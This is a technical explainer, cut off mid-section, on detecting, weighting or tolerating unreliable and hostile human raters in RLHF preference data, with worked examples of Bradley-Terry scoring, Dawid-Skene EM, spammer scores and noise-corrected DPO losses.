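# Filtering bad raters versus tolerating them in human feedback pipelines

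## How human ratings train a model, and what can be done about bad ones

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgments of its replies. A model that has only learned to predict text can write fluently and still give useless or unsafe replies. Paying experts to write ideal replies for it to copy is expensive, and people often find it much easier to say which of two replies is better. So developers collect thousands of these choices and train the model to produce the kind of reply people prefer.

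The people who make the choices are called raters, annotators, labelers or crowd workers. Some rush because they are paid by the item, some misjudge technical answers in good faith, and someone with a grudge could vote for bad answers on purpose. A developer can filter bad ratings by removing raters, or single labels, that look unreliable before training starts. Or the developer can tolerate them by keeping the suspect labels and choosing a training method whose result those labels can change only a little.

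### From a rater's choice to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. The resulting record is a preference comparison, which consists of the prompt, the winning answer and the losing answer.

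The record does not show how much better the winner was, or why it won. To get numbers out of such records, developers assume that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater picking answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, uses the gap between two responses' scores, A's minus B's, to calculate the probability that A wins. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins. Adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the gaps have meaning.

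A reward model learns to predict these scores. It is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to minimize the average of −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons, which amounts to maximizing the probability of the raters' recorded choices. Developers then train the language model itself to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes this process. OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons, so one careless ranking can add dozens of related bad labels to the data.

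Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that developers can compute an answer's score from the language model itself. The score is a constant, β, times the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the model in training assigns to the answer to the probability that the starting model assigned to it. Putting that score into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that developers can minimize directly on the comparisons. A wrong label therefore affects the language model directly rather than through a reward model.

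### What one flipped label does

One flipped vote shrinks the fitted gap between two answers more when raters mostly agree, but it erases the lead only when the count is close. Suppose ten raters compare two answers and nine choose A. The gap is log(9/1), or about 2.2. If one of A's votes is flipped, the count becomes eight to two and the gap falls by 0.8, to about 1.4. If the count had been six to four, the flip would have reduced the gap by only 0.4, but the answers would have been tied.

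Real preference data often has one label per pair, and a reward model uses the same parameters for every pair, so a flipped label also changes the scores of similar answers elsewhere. The size of the effect depends on what the model has already learned. In the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive for DPO, each comparison is weighted by sigmoid(r(loser) − r(winner)), and the ordinary reward-model loss contains the same factor. If the model already scores A above B by 3, a correct label has a weight of about 0.05 and a flipped one about 0.95, roughly twenty times as much. The weighting focuses training on pairs the model still gets wrong, and in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, a version without it could make the language model degenerate. But once a model is roughly right, the pairs it seems to get wrong include most of the mislabeled ones.

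Leaderboards show the same sensitivity in a simpler setting. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, ranks language models by their Bradley-Terry scores. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing 2 of its 57,477 votes changed which model ranked first. In both votes, the runner-up had lost to a model ranked below fortieth, and such surprising results affect the scores most. This is a worst case, because the researchers searched for the most damaging votes to remove and the top two models had nearly equal scores. On MT-bench, which uses expert raters and prepared questions, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. These figures do not carry over to reward models, but small changes in the data can reverse close comparisons there too.

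### The raters people call bad

| Rater | What the rater does | How the errors line up |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | Clicks at random, or picks the same position every time | Independent if random; shared if many pick the same position |
| Unskilled | Tries, but cannot judge the harder items | Mostly independent, except where a fluent wrong answer fools everyone |
| Consistently biased | Favors length, layout or tone whatever the quality | Shared with everyone who has the same bias |
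| AI-using | Submits a chatbot's choice as their own | Shared with others who use a similar chatbot |
| Hostile | Picks the worse answer on purpose | Always away from the truth |
| Coordinated | Gives wrong answers that match those of other raters or accounts | Shared by design |
| Subtle | Answers well on most items and wrongly on a chosen few | All on the chosen items |
| Holder of a minority view | Judges with care, by values that most other raters do not hold | Shared within the group, and not errors |

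A spammer is a rater whose answers carry no information about the item. *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection* (2024) lists random guessing, repeating one answer and software bots among the common forms. A rater can spam without bad intent, so *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (2013) models skill and intention separately. In its model, an honest rater whose skill is far too low for the tasks answers almost at random, and so produces the same data as a spammer.

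For training, the last column of the table matters more than the rater's motive. Suppose a share e of labels, the noise rate, flips at random. If honest raters would choose A over B with probability p, the noisy labels favor A with probability e + (1 − 2e)p. When p is 0.9 and the noise rate is 20%, that probability is 0.74. The fitted gap in log-odds falls from 2.2 to about 1.0, but A still leads, and more labels make its lead more certain. On average, the order survives as long as fewer than half the labels flip.

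When rater errors share a direction, collecting more labels from the same workforce does not remove the bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through the case of raters whose judgment shifts under stressful working conditions. If a fraction f of the labels comes from such raters, and their chance of choosing A is higher by δ, the observed probability moves by f × δ. With f at 0.2 and δ at 0.15, an even pair moves from 0.50 to 0.53. The resulting reward gap is only 0.12, but in the idealized optimum of the next training stage, the odds of A over B grow by a factor of e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting. At λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple.

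Shared conditions also reduce the number of independent raters a workforce is equivalent to. In the same paper's illustration, 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each cluster, are equivalent to about 48 independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis, and nobody has measured these correlations among RLHF raters. Still, the arithmetic of the shift applies to any bias that many raters share, whether it comes from fatigue, use of the same chatbot or a conspiracy.

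Standard methods mostly assume that this problem doesn't exist. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* that majority voting implicitly treats raters as equally reliable and independent. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) similarly notes that one way to justify the Bradley-Terry formula for human raters is to assume that their biases are independent.

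Hostile raters are not always the worst case, because someone who reliably picks the worse answer gives as much information as a perfect rater, provided the developer notices the reversal. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes methods that detect consistent reversal and flip the labels. It also notes that reversing every score and every rater's trust value at once fits the data equally well, so developers need information from outside the fit to tell which group of raters is honest.

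The table includes raters with minority views because filters often cannot tell them from bad raters. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish four kinds of recorded preference and recommend a different treatment for each. They would exclude or down-weight answers from people who have no real preference. For preferences that people make up on the spot, they recommend better questions and cautious interpretation. Where the rating task itself produced the answer, they would repair the task or screen the raters. They would keep genuine preferences, including those that conflict. The scheme is sensible, but applying it requires more evidence than one label per pair, such as the same rater's answer to the same question a week later.

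### What a developer can do

The bluntest response to bad ratings is to exclude the rater. A developer can do this before the work starts, using a screening test, or later, if the rater's record looks poor. To check that record, the developer can mix in gold questions, which have known answers, or use overlap, where several raters judge the same item and the developer compares their answers.

A gentler version keeps every rater and weights each label by the rater's estimated reliability. This takes a rater model, a statistical estimate of how accurate or biased each rater is. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) adds reliability to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that rater s chooses A over B with probability sigmoid(β_s × (r(A) − r(B))). Here β_s is 1 for an ideal rater, 0 for a random clicker and −1 for an adversary, and the algorithm estimates the scores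 and the β values together. (This β is unrelated to the constant in DPO.) *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to DPO, which ordinarily treats a 3-to-2 vote the same as a 5-to-0 vote. Its method estimates each rater's pattern of mistakes, infers the most likely true preference for each pair, and gives more weight to pairs on which the reliable raters agree.

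Other responses target labels rather than raters. A developer can drop individual comparisons that look wrong, or train with a robust loss, which limits how much a wrong label can contribute. The simplest response is to do nothing and rely on the volume of labels, which the arithmetic above supports when errors are independent but not when raters share them.

Excluding or weighting raters requires a record of who gave each label. Each record in Shejole and colleagues' data lists a winner, a loser and a worker, whereas the standard DPO record has only a prompt and two answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk observe that rater IDs are not reliably available in the RLHF datasets open to analysis. Much of the appeal of robust losses is that most of them don't use rater IDs.

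"Filtering" can mean removing labels or removing raters, and many studies that use the word remove labels without considering raters. For example, in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) keep a pair only if a reward model's confidence in its preferred response is high enough. Their noisy labels are simulated, so there are no individual raters to exclude. "Weighting" is ambiguous in the same way. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a reliability weight without considering who made it. Because there are as many weights as comparisons, the method has to assume that most comparisons are sound and lower the weights only for the minority that do not fit.

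Bad raters are easier to identify than bad single labels because evidence about a rater accumulates over many comparisons. InstructGPT's trained contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Suppose honest raters choosing between two answers agree at that rate, while a spammer who flips a coin agrees with anyone half the time. A single disagreement is weak evidence, since the spammer disagrees in 50% of cases and the honest rater in 27%. Over 100 shared comparisons, however, the honest rater would be expected to agree 73 times and the spammer 50, with chance variation of about 5 either way, so the developer can tell them apart quite easily. Gao and colleagues found that their filter left the noise rate unchanged when every pair was equally likely to have its label flipped. If the flipped labels had come from a few identifiable people, a check on raters could have found them.

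The advantage shifts to label-level filtering when a bad rater is subtle and has an overall record that looks excellent. Excluding that person, if anyone noticed the problem, would also discard many good labels, whereas a label-level method could in principle remove only the wrong ones. Both kinds of filter can also mistake dissent for error. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) notes that many rater-level methods look for unusual labeling behavior. A careful person with uncommon values also labels unusually, so these methods can flag that person as a bad rater. A label-level filter that relies on a reward model tends to discard labels to which the model assigns low probability, including correct labels on points the model has not yet learned.

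With 10,000 judgments, a project can label 10,000 pairs once or 2,000 pairs five times, and every gold question uses a judgment that could have gone to a new pair. A method that beats plain training on the same dataset may still lose to plain training on the larger dataset that could have been collected without overlap and gold questions. Studies of filtering and robust training therefore need to show which approach produces the better model at equal cost, and against which raters.

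## Theory: when bad raters can be identified

A developer must identify bad raters before excluding them or correcting for them. In most preference data nobody knows the right answers, so the evidence has to come from gold questions or from overlap between raters. Fairly elementary probability shows how well each method can identify bad raters.

### What it is worth to know a rater's accuracy

Suppose five raters compare the same two answers. Each picks the better answer 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are right:

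10 × 0.75³ × 0.25² + 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 + 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.90

| Raters who vote | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Five honest raters | 90% |
| Three honest raters and two random clickers | 77% |
| Three honest raters and two who are always wrong | 42% |
| The three honest raters alone | 84% |

Random clickers do less harm because half their votes are right. If two raters always vote wrong, the majority is right only when all three honest raters are, which happens 0.75³ = 42% of the time. Excluding the two bad raters makes the majority right 84% of the time in either case. This is still below the original 90% because three honest votes carry less information than five.

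Exclusion gives every rater a weight of one or zero, and a developer who knows each rater's accuracy can do better than that. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, analyze a rule that Nitzan and Paroush proved optimal in 1982. If errors are independent, and A and B are equally likely to be the better answer before anyone votes, the developer should add up the votes with the weight

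w = log(p / (1 − p))

for a rater with accuracy p. This is Bayes' rule in another form. A vote for A from such a rater multiplies the odds that A is better by p / (1 − p), and logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. An honest rater at 75% gets a weight of log 3, or 1.1. A random clicker gets log 1, which is zero, so for clickers exclusion is exactly the right policy. A rater who is right only 5% of the time gets −2.9, which means that a vote for A from this person is strong evidence for B.

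When two of these 5% raters join the three honest ones, a simple majority is right 46% of the time. Excluding the two raises that to 84%, and keeping them with log-odds weights raises it to 98%. The two bad raters agree on about nine comparisons in ten, and their reversed votes then have a combined weight of 5.9, more than the 3.3 of the three honest raters when they all agree. When the two disagree, their votes cancel out and the honest majority decides. Berend and Kontorovich measure a group's information by adding up (p − 1/2) × w over its members, and show that the chance of a wrong group decision is small exactly when this sum is large. By that measure, a rater who is wrong 95% of the time contributes nearly five times as much information as an honest one.

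All of this assumes that the developer knows p. If the estimate comes from a test of four questions and the rater gets all four wrong, the estimated accuracy is zero, the weight is minus infinity, and the rater's reversed vote overrides everyone else's. A rater who clicks at random has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four wrong. For short tests, Berend and Kontorovich analyze a different weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half, which always lies between -0.5 and 0.5. However, a group weighted this way cannot take full advantage of a single excellent member or a single reliably wrong one.

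### Testing raters on questions with known answers

A developer can estimate a rater's accuracy directly by counting how many gold questions the rater gets right. If a developer uses 20 two-choice questions and excludes anyone who gets fewer than 13 right, random clickers will average 10, but some will pass by chance. Honest raters who are 75% accurate will average 15, and some of them will fail.

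| Pass mark out of 20 | Random clickers who fail | Honest 75% raters who fail |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 75% | 4% |
| 13 | 87% | 10% |
| 14 | 94% | 21% |

Moving the pass mark only trades one error for the other. Asking more questions reduces both. With 40 questions and a pass mark of 26, about 96% of clickers and about 5% of honest raters fail.

The effect of these error rates depends on the share of clickers in the workforce. If 10 raters in 100 are clickers, the 20-question test removes about nine clickers and about nine honest raters. Clickers then make up less than 2% of the remaining raters, but about half of those removed were honest. The real share of honest raters among those removed may be higher, because honest raters also fail checks for reasons other than low skill. *Balancing Quality and Variation* cites work by Gadiraju and colleagues (2015), who found that genuine raters sometimes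 fail attention checks and so look like spammers.

The same test is nearly useless against a rater who is mostly good. A rater who has the honest rater's 75% skill but deliberately reverses 5% of answers has an expected score of 0.95 × 75% + 0.05 × 25% = 72.5%, or 14.5 questions out of 20, compared with 15 for an honest rater. About 16% of such raters fail the test, compared with 10% of honest ones. To separate the two as well as 20 questions separate clickers from honest raters, the developer would need roughly 1,800 gold questions per person. That figure assumes every honest rater is exactly 75% accurate. Honest raters' accuracy varies by far more than 2.5 points, so no pass mark could pick out the saboteur. If the reversed answers all concern one topic that the gold questions don't cover, the score will not change at all.

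How many gold questions should a developer use, given that each one takes the place of a real item? Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked this out for raters who estimate quantities such as prices, each with a personal bias to correct. If a rater answers ℓ items and k of them are gold, the average squared error is proportional to

(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k)

The first factor shrinks as the developer learns more about the rater's bias, and the second grows as fewer answers go to real items. The best k is close to the square root of ℓ. A rater who answers 100 items should see about nine or ten gold questions, and the 20-question test above suits someone who answers 400. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) gives the same rule of thumb and warns that workers start to recognize and flag repeated gold questions when the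 pool is small.

The square-root rule applies when gold questions are the only evidence about raters. If the developer also compares raters' answers on the ordinary items to estimate their biases, the best number of gold questions in Liu and colleagues' idealized design drops to about ℓ divided by the square root of the number of items. With 10,000 items and 100 answers per rater, that is one gold question. They add that this joint method can perform badly when its statistical model of the raters is wrong.

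### Estimating accuracy when nobody knows the answers

The classic method for learning about raters from their disagreements comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often each observer made mistakes in patient records when no one could say what the true entry was. Their model has two ingredients. One is the share of items for which each answer is true. The other is a confusion matrix for each rater, with a row for each possible true answer, listing how likely the rater is to give each response. For an honest rater who is 75% accurate at choosing between A and B, it looks like this:

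| | Rater picks A | Rater picks B |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B is better | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The two rows need not mirror each other. For example, a rater who favors whichever answer comes first has a high chance of picking A in both.

The developer could fill in the confusion matrices by counting if they knew the true answers, or infer the true answers with Bayes' rule if they knew the matrices. They know neither, so the method, called expectation-maximization (EM), starts by guessing one, then alternates between two steps. The maximization step updates the matrices, treating the current guesses about the true answers as correct. The expectation step updates those guesses, treating the matrices as correct. The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing significantly.

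In a small example of one round of EM, four raters judge six comparisons, and one of them, Kim, picks the first answer every time. The example starts EM from the share of votes for each answer, as Raykar and Yu (2012) do in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*.

| Comparison | Ines | Jon | Kim | Leo | Starting chance that A is better | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
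| 1 | A | A | A | A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | A | A | A | A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | A | A | A | B | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 4 | B | B | A | B | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 5 | B | B | A | B | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 6 | B | A | A | B | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The starting chances add up to 3.75, so A is better in 3.75 comparisons' worth of data and B in the other 2.25. Ines picked A on the first three, which account for 1 + 1 + 0.75 = 2.75 of the 3.75. Her estimated chance of picking A when A is better is therefore 2.75 / 3.75 = 0.73. She picked B on the last three, which account for 2.0 of the 2.25, and that gives 0.89. The same counting for the others completes the maximization step:

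| Rater | Picks A when A is better | Picks B when B is better |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Jon | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Kim | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Leo | 0.53 | 1.00 |

Comparison 6 was a tie, with Ines and Leo for B and Jon and Kim for A. For the expectation step, the developer takes the overall share of comparisons in which A is better, 3.75 / 6 = 0.625, and multiplies it by the chance of each observed vote if A is better. Then the same for B:

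- If A is better: 0.625 × 0.27 × 0.87 × 1.00 × 0.47 = 0.067
- If B is better: 0.375 × 0.89 × 0.33 × 1.00 × 1.00 = 0.111

The chance that A is better is 0.067 / (0.067 + 0.111), or 38%. Kim's vote multiplies both lines by 1.00, so it has no effect, leaving two votes against one. A second round lowers the chance to 22%, and a third lowers it to about 10%.

Six comparisons are far too few for real use. Leo's estimate of 1.00, which means he never picks A when B is better, rests on the equivalent of 2.25 comparisons. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020) report in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* that EM often produces implausible estimates of exactly 0 or 1. Their software adds a prior that acts roughly like eight imaginary ratings per row, 60% of them correct. This would lower Leo's estimate to about 0.69 until more evidence came in.

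Dawid and Skene described EM as "slow but sure". Each round never lowers the likelihood of the observed votes, but the algorithm may stop at a local maximum. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore stress the choice of starting point, and describe methods that compute one from the joint statistics of answers from pairs or triples of raters.

For preference data, Huang and colleagues use the same procedure with a three-by-three matrix, because a rater can also call a tie. A rater who avoids commitment has high numbers in the tie column. The method drops every pair whose most probable true label is a tie, since DPO needs a winner. To weight pairs by how far the reliable raters agree, it reduces each matrix to one reliability score, the average of its diagonal, which loses the pattern of the rater's errors. A rater who consistently reverses A and B gets a low score but never a negative one, so their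 vote counts as dissent when the method weights the pair, even though EM reverses that vote when it infers the label.

### The spammer score

Kim's confusion matrix has two identical rows: whichever answer is better, the chances are 1.00 for A and 0.00 for B. A rater who flips a coin also has identical rows, with 0.5 and 0.5 in each. That has to be so for anyone who ignores the content. The rows describe how responses change with the truth, and this person's responses do not depend on it. Raykar and Yu take this as the definition of a spammer. Write α for the chance of picking A when A is better, and β for the chance of picking B when B is better. Identical rows mean α = 1 − β, so the score is

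S = (α + β − 1)²

The score is 0 for a spammer and 1 for a perfect rater. In the worked example, Ines scores 0.39, Jon and Leo both score 0.28, and Kim scores exactly 0. For more than two possible answers, Raykar and Yu add up the squared differences between every pair of rows and rescale the total to lie between 0 and 1. A rater who chooses three categories 50%, 25% and 25% of the time, regardless of the true answer, also scores 0.

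The score can differ sharply from accuracy. Suppose raters mark replies as safe or unsafe, and 90% of the replies are safe. Someone who marks everything safe without reading is 90% accurate and has a spammer score of zero. A conscientious rater who is right 75% of the time on both kinds is less accurate but scores 0.25. A rater who reliably reverses the labels, and is right 5% of the time on both kinds, scores 0.81, because squaring removes the minus sign. Raykar and Yu intend this, pointing out that EM can flip a malicious rater's labels but can't recover anything from a spammer's. Their algorithm, which needs no gold questions, gives each rater a prior centered on a score of zero, estimates from the data how narrow that prior should be, and drops the raters for whom it comes out very narrow.

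*Balancing Quality and Variation* contrasts Raykar and Yu's definition of a spammer, someone who labels at random, with a 2015 definition by Rothwell and colleagues, in which spammers act intentionally and repeat patterns to finish quickly. Kim would count as a spammer under either definition, but a tired, well-meaning rater who has stopped reading would count only under Raykar and Yu's.

### Why at least three raters must overlap

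The Dawid-Skene model cannot identify bad raters if each pair has only one label, because no two raters judge the same pair. Two raters per pair are also too few. With two possible answers, their joint labels give three independent frequencies, but the model has five unknowns: two for each rater and one for the share of pairs where A is better. A third rater raises both counts to seven.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow if each rater has a single accuracy p, the same for both true answers. Let c = 2p − 1, so that c is 1 for a perfect rater, 0 for a clicker and −1 for someone always wrong. Two independent raters then agree with probability (1 + c₁c₂) / 2. Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and

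c₁² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64

So c₁ is 0.8, and the three raters are 90%, 80% and 70% accurate. With only the first two raters, an agreement rate of 74% would fit accuracies of 90% and 80%, about 85% for both, or 100% and 74%.

Ibrahim and colleagues give the general result that raters' confusion matrices can be recovered, up to a relabeling of the answers, if at least three raters label enough of the same items and their matrices are non-singular. With two possible answers, a matrix is non-singular if and only if the rater is not a spammer. A clicker, for example, would make the calculation above divide zero by zero.

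Developers do run the method with fewer raters. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combines labels from only two language models this way, starting EM from 400 human gold annotations and adding a prior that favors accurate raters. This can be reasonable, but the gold labels and the prior then determine what the two models' agreement cannot.

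### How the whole solution can flip

The equation c₁² = 0.64 also has the root c₁ = −0.8. With that root, the three raters are 10%, 20% and 30% accurate, and they agree with each other as often as before. The full Dawid-Skene model has the same ambiguity that *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* describes for trust values. Swapping A and B in every true answer, and swapping the rows of every confusion matrix to match, doesn't change the likelihood of the observed votes, however many votes there are.

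EM started from the majority vote will normally settle on the solution in which the majority is mostly right. That is sensible if raters are better than chance on balance, but if they aren't, EM makes the labels worse than the majority vote did. Suppose two of five raters are 90% accurate and the other three are 10% accurate, perhaps because they read the rating scale upside down. The majority vote is right on only 22% of items. With enough items, EM will estimate the three bad raters' accuracy at 90% and the two good raters' at 10%, and then reverse the good raters' votes. The share of correct labels falls from 22% to about 1%.

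Very little outside information is needed to prevent this. If a rater is either 90% or 10% accurate, five gold questions are enough to tell which with 99% reliability. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark for models that process video and sound, fixed the true labels of a trusted subset and set each rater's initial confusion matrix from errors on that subset. For in-house experts, it added a prior worth 50 correct answers, which treated them as reliable from the first round. Pullin and colleagues' 60% prior applies the same idea more weakly, by assuming that raters are probably better than chance.

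Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, show how to separate honest raters from adversaries without outside information. If honest raters make independent errors, their table of agreement rates has a simple mathematical structure, which adversaries need not follow, and the method uses this to sort raters into two groups. In principle, it needs only more than K² honest raters, where K is the number of possible answers, so five are enough for a choice between A and B, however many adversaries there are. Identifying which group is honest does require outside information, so they assume either that most raters are honest or that the developer can vouch for one rater.

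### When errors are not independent

Every calculation so far multiplies the raters' probabilities together, which is valid only if their mistakes are independent given the true answer. Differences in item difficulty are enough to break this independence. Suppose half the comparisons are easy and every rater gets them right 95% of the time, while the other half are hard and every rater gets them right 55% of the time. Each rater is still 75% accurate overall, and none of them is a bad rater. But a majority of five is now right about 80% of the time, instead of the 90% that independence would give, because the mistakes are concentrated on the same items.

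The Dawid-Skene model assigns each rater one confusion matrix for all items, so it cannot represent differences in item difficulty. In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) call the model justifiably popular but argue that it misdescribes real rating data. They add terms for each item's difficulty and for how sharply it separates good raters from poor ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that their reliability scores already account for difficulty, so a rater would not be penalized for drawing many ambiguous pairs. However, their model has no difficulty term. Spreading an uncertain pair across the rows of the matrix reduces the penalty, but a rater who mostly sees hard pairs will still look worse than an equally skilled rater who sees easy ones.

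Shared behavior does more damage than shared difficulty. Suppose three honest raters are each right 75% of the time, and two accounts click at random but always match each other. Two independent raters can agree every time only if both follow the truth perfectly or both give one fixed answer on every item. These two accounts vary their answers, so over many items the likelihood is higher when the model treats them as perfect and the honest raters as guessing at random than when it identifies both groups correctly. Ibrahim and colleagues describe extensions that first cluster raters whose answers move together, then count each cluster more like a single rater. Raters with the same training can need this treatment as much as accounts with the same owner.

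### When there is no single true answer

The remaining assumption, that each comparison has one correct result, is the hardest to defend for preferences. If three of five careful raters like concise answers and the other two like detailed ones, the concise answer wins by three votes to two in every pair with one concise and one detailed answer.

EM starts with a 60% chance that the concise answer is better. The maximization step then estimates that the three raters who chose it are 60% accurate and the two who chose the detailed answer are 40% accurate. In the expectation step, each vote for the concise answer multiplies its odds by 1.5. Each vote for the detailed answer does the same, because it comes from a rater now estimated to be wrong more often than right. The model therefore treats a three-to-two split as a unanimous vote for the concise answer, whose probability rises to 88% after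 one round and practically 100% after two. In a real dataset these raters would also agree on many pairs, such as those where one answer is plainly false, and that would keep the minority's estimated accuracy above one half. Their votes would then still count in favor of the detailed answer, but with less weight.

Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that "a latent true preference exists" for every comparison. They mean this as a statistical summary of conflicting opinions, not a claim that one answer is objectively correct. This is a fair description of the resulting label, but it changes what the reliability score means, because a rater can be "unreliable" simply by disagreeing with the summary.

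## Theory: when bad labels can be tolerated

A developer who keeps suspect labels needs an assumption about how wrong labels arise, but doesn't need to know who gave them. These assumptions range from the mildest, that labels flip at random, to the harshest, that an attacker who knows the training method chooses some of the labels.

### Correcting the loss for random flips

In the simplest case, every label has the same chance e, below one half, of being flipped, regardless of the prompt, the answers or the rater. These flips shrink the fitted gap between two answers' scores, but a developer who knows e can change the loss to correct for this.

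Suppose the model currently gives the better of two answers a 74% chance of winning. Its loss is −log 0.74 = 0.30 on a right label and −log 0.26 = 1.35 on a flipped one. At a noise rate of 20%, the average loss is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 1.35 = 0.51, whereas clean labels would give 0.30. The developer wants a corrected loss, C, whose average over the flips equals the clean loss. Nobody knows which answer is really better, so the same rule has to work in both cases:

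- If A is better: (1 − e) × C(A) + e × C(B) = loss(A)
- If B is better: e × C(A) + (1 − e) × C(B) = loss(B)

Here loss(A) is the ordinary loss on a label that favors A. Multiply the first equation by 1 − e and the second by e, then subtract. The terms in C(B) cancel, and since (1 − e)² − e² = 1 − 2e, the left side becomes (1 − 2e) × C(A). With L for the loss on the label as given and L′ for the loss on the reversed label, the result is

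corrected loss = ((1 − e) × L − e × L′) / (1 − 2e)

In the example, a correct label now has a loss of (0.8 × 0.30 − 0.2 × 1.35) / 0.6 = −0.05, and a flipped one has a loss of (0.8 × 1.35 − 0.2 × 0.30) / 0.6 = 1.70. The average is 0.8 × (−0.05) + 0.2 × 1.70 = 0.30, which equals the correct label's original loss.

The average comes out right at any noise rate below one half, but the two values it averages move further apart:

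| Noise rate | Corrected loss, right label | Corrected loss, flipped label | Average | Labels needed, compared with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.17 | 1.48 | 0.30 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | −0.05 | 1.70 | 0.30 | 2.8 times |
| 40% | −1.80 | 3.45 | 0.30 | 25 times |
| 45% | −4.43 | 6.08 | 0.30 | 100 times |

The variance of the corrected loss is e(1 − e)(L′ − L)² / (1 − 2e)², which rises from 0.49 at a noise rate of 20% to 27 at 45%. Leaving out the division by 1 − 2e would keep the variance small, but it would also shrink the difference in loss between a good model and a bad one, so the two would be no easier to tell apart.

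Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues derived this correction for any bounded loss on two-class labels in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). Their version allows a different noise rate for each true class and divides by one minus the sum of the two rates. For a single rater, Raykar and Yu square this divisor to get their spammer score. The divisor is zero for a spammer, whose labels no formula can correct.

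*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) puts the DPO loss into the formula and calls the result robust DPO. It shows that robust DPO needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels as DPO needs on clean data, which gives the last column of the table. The proof that the error shrinks to zero with more data covers only log-linear models, in which training adjusts weights on fixed features. For neural networks in general, the bound leaves some error however much data there is. Still, in a test on movie reviews with 40% of labels flipped, robust DPO did as well as DPO on clean labels.

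### When the noise rate is wrong

Both papers assume in their proofs that the developer knows e, and both tune it by cross-validation in practice. Overestimating it is the worse mistake. In the earlier example, honest raters choose A 90% of the time and 20% of labels flip, so A wins 74% of the recorded comparisons. With enough labels, the corrected loss is lowest where the model's probability for A is

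(0.74 − e) / (1 − 2e)

This gives the right answer, 0.90, if the developer sets e to 0.2. Setting it to 0.1 gives 0.80, a partial correction. Setting it to 0.3 gives 1.10. No probability can exceed 1, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and training widens the gap without limit. The developer can't infer the noise rate from the 74% alone, because honest raters who split 74 to 26 would produce the same record.

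The same runaway can happen at the correct noise rate if each pair has only one label. As the model becomes more certain of that label, L falls toward zero while −e × L′ falls without limit, so a flexible model can keep lowering the corrected loss by memorizing the label, whether or not it is right. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) analyzes this problem for examples that appear only a few times in the data and finds a substantial chance that the correction generalizes worse on these examples than label smoothing, a gentler method.

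### Label smoothing has the opposite effect

Label smoothing trains the model as if each label were slightly uncertain. For preference comparisons, the loss is

smoothed loss = (1 − e) × L + e × L′

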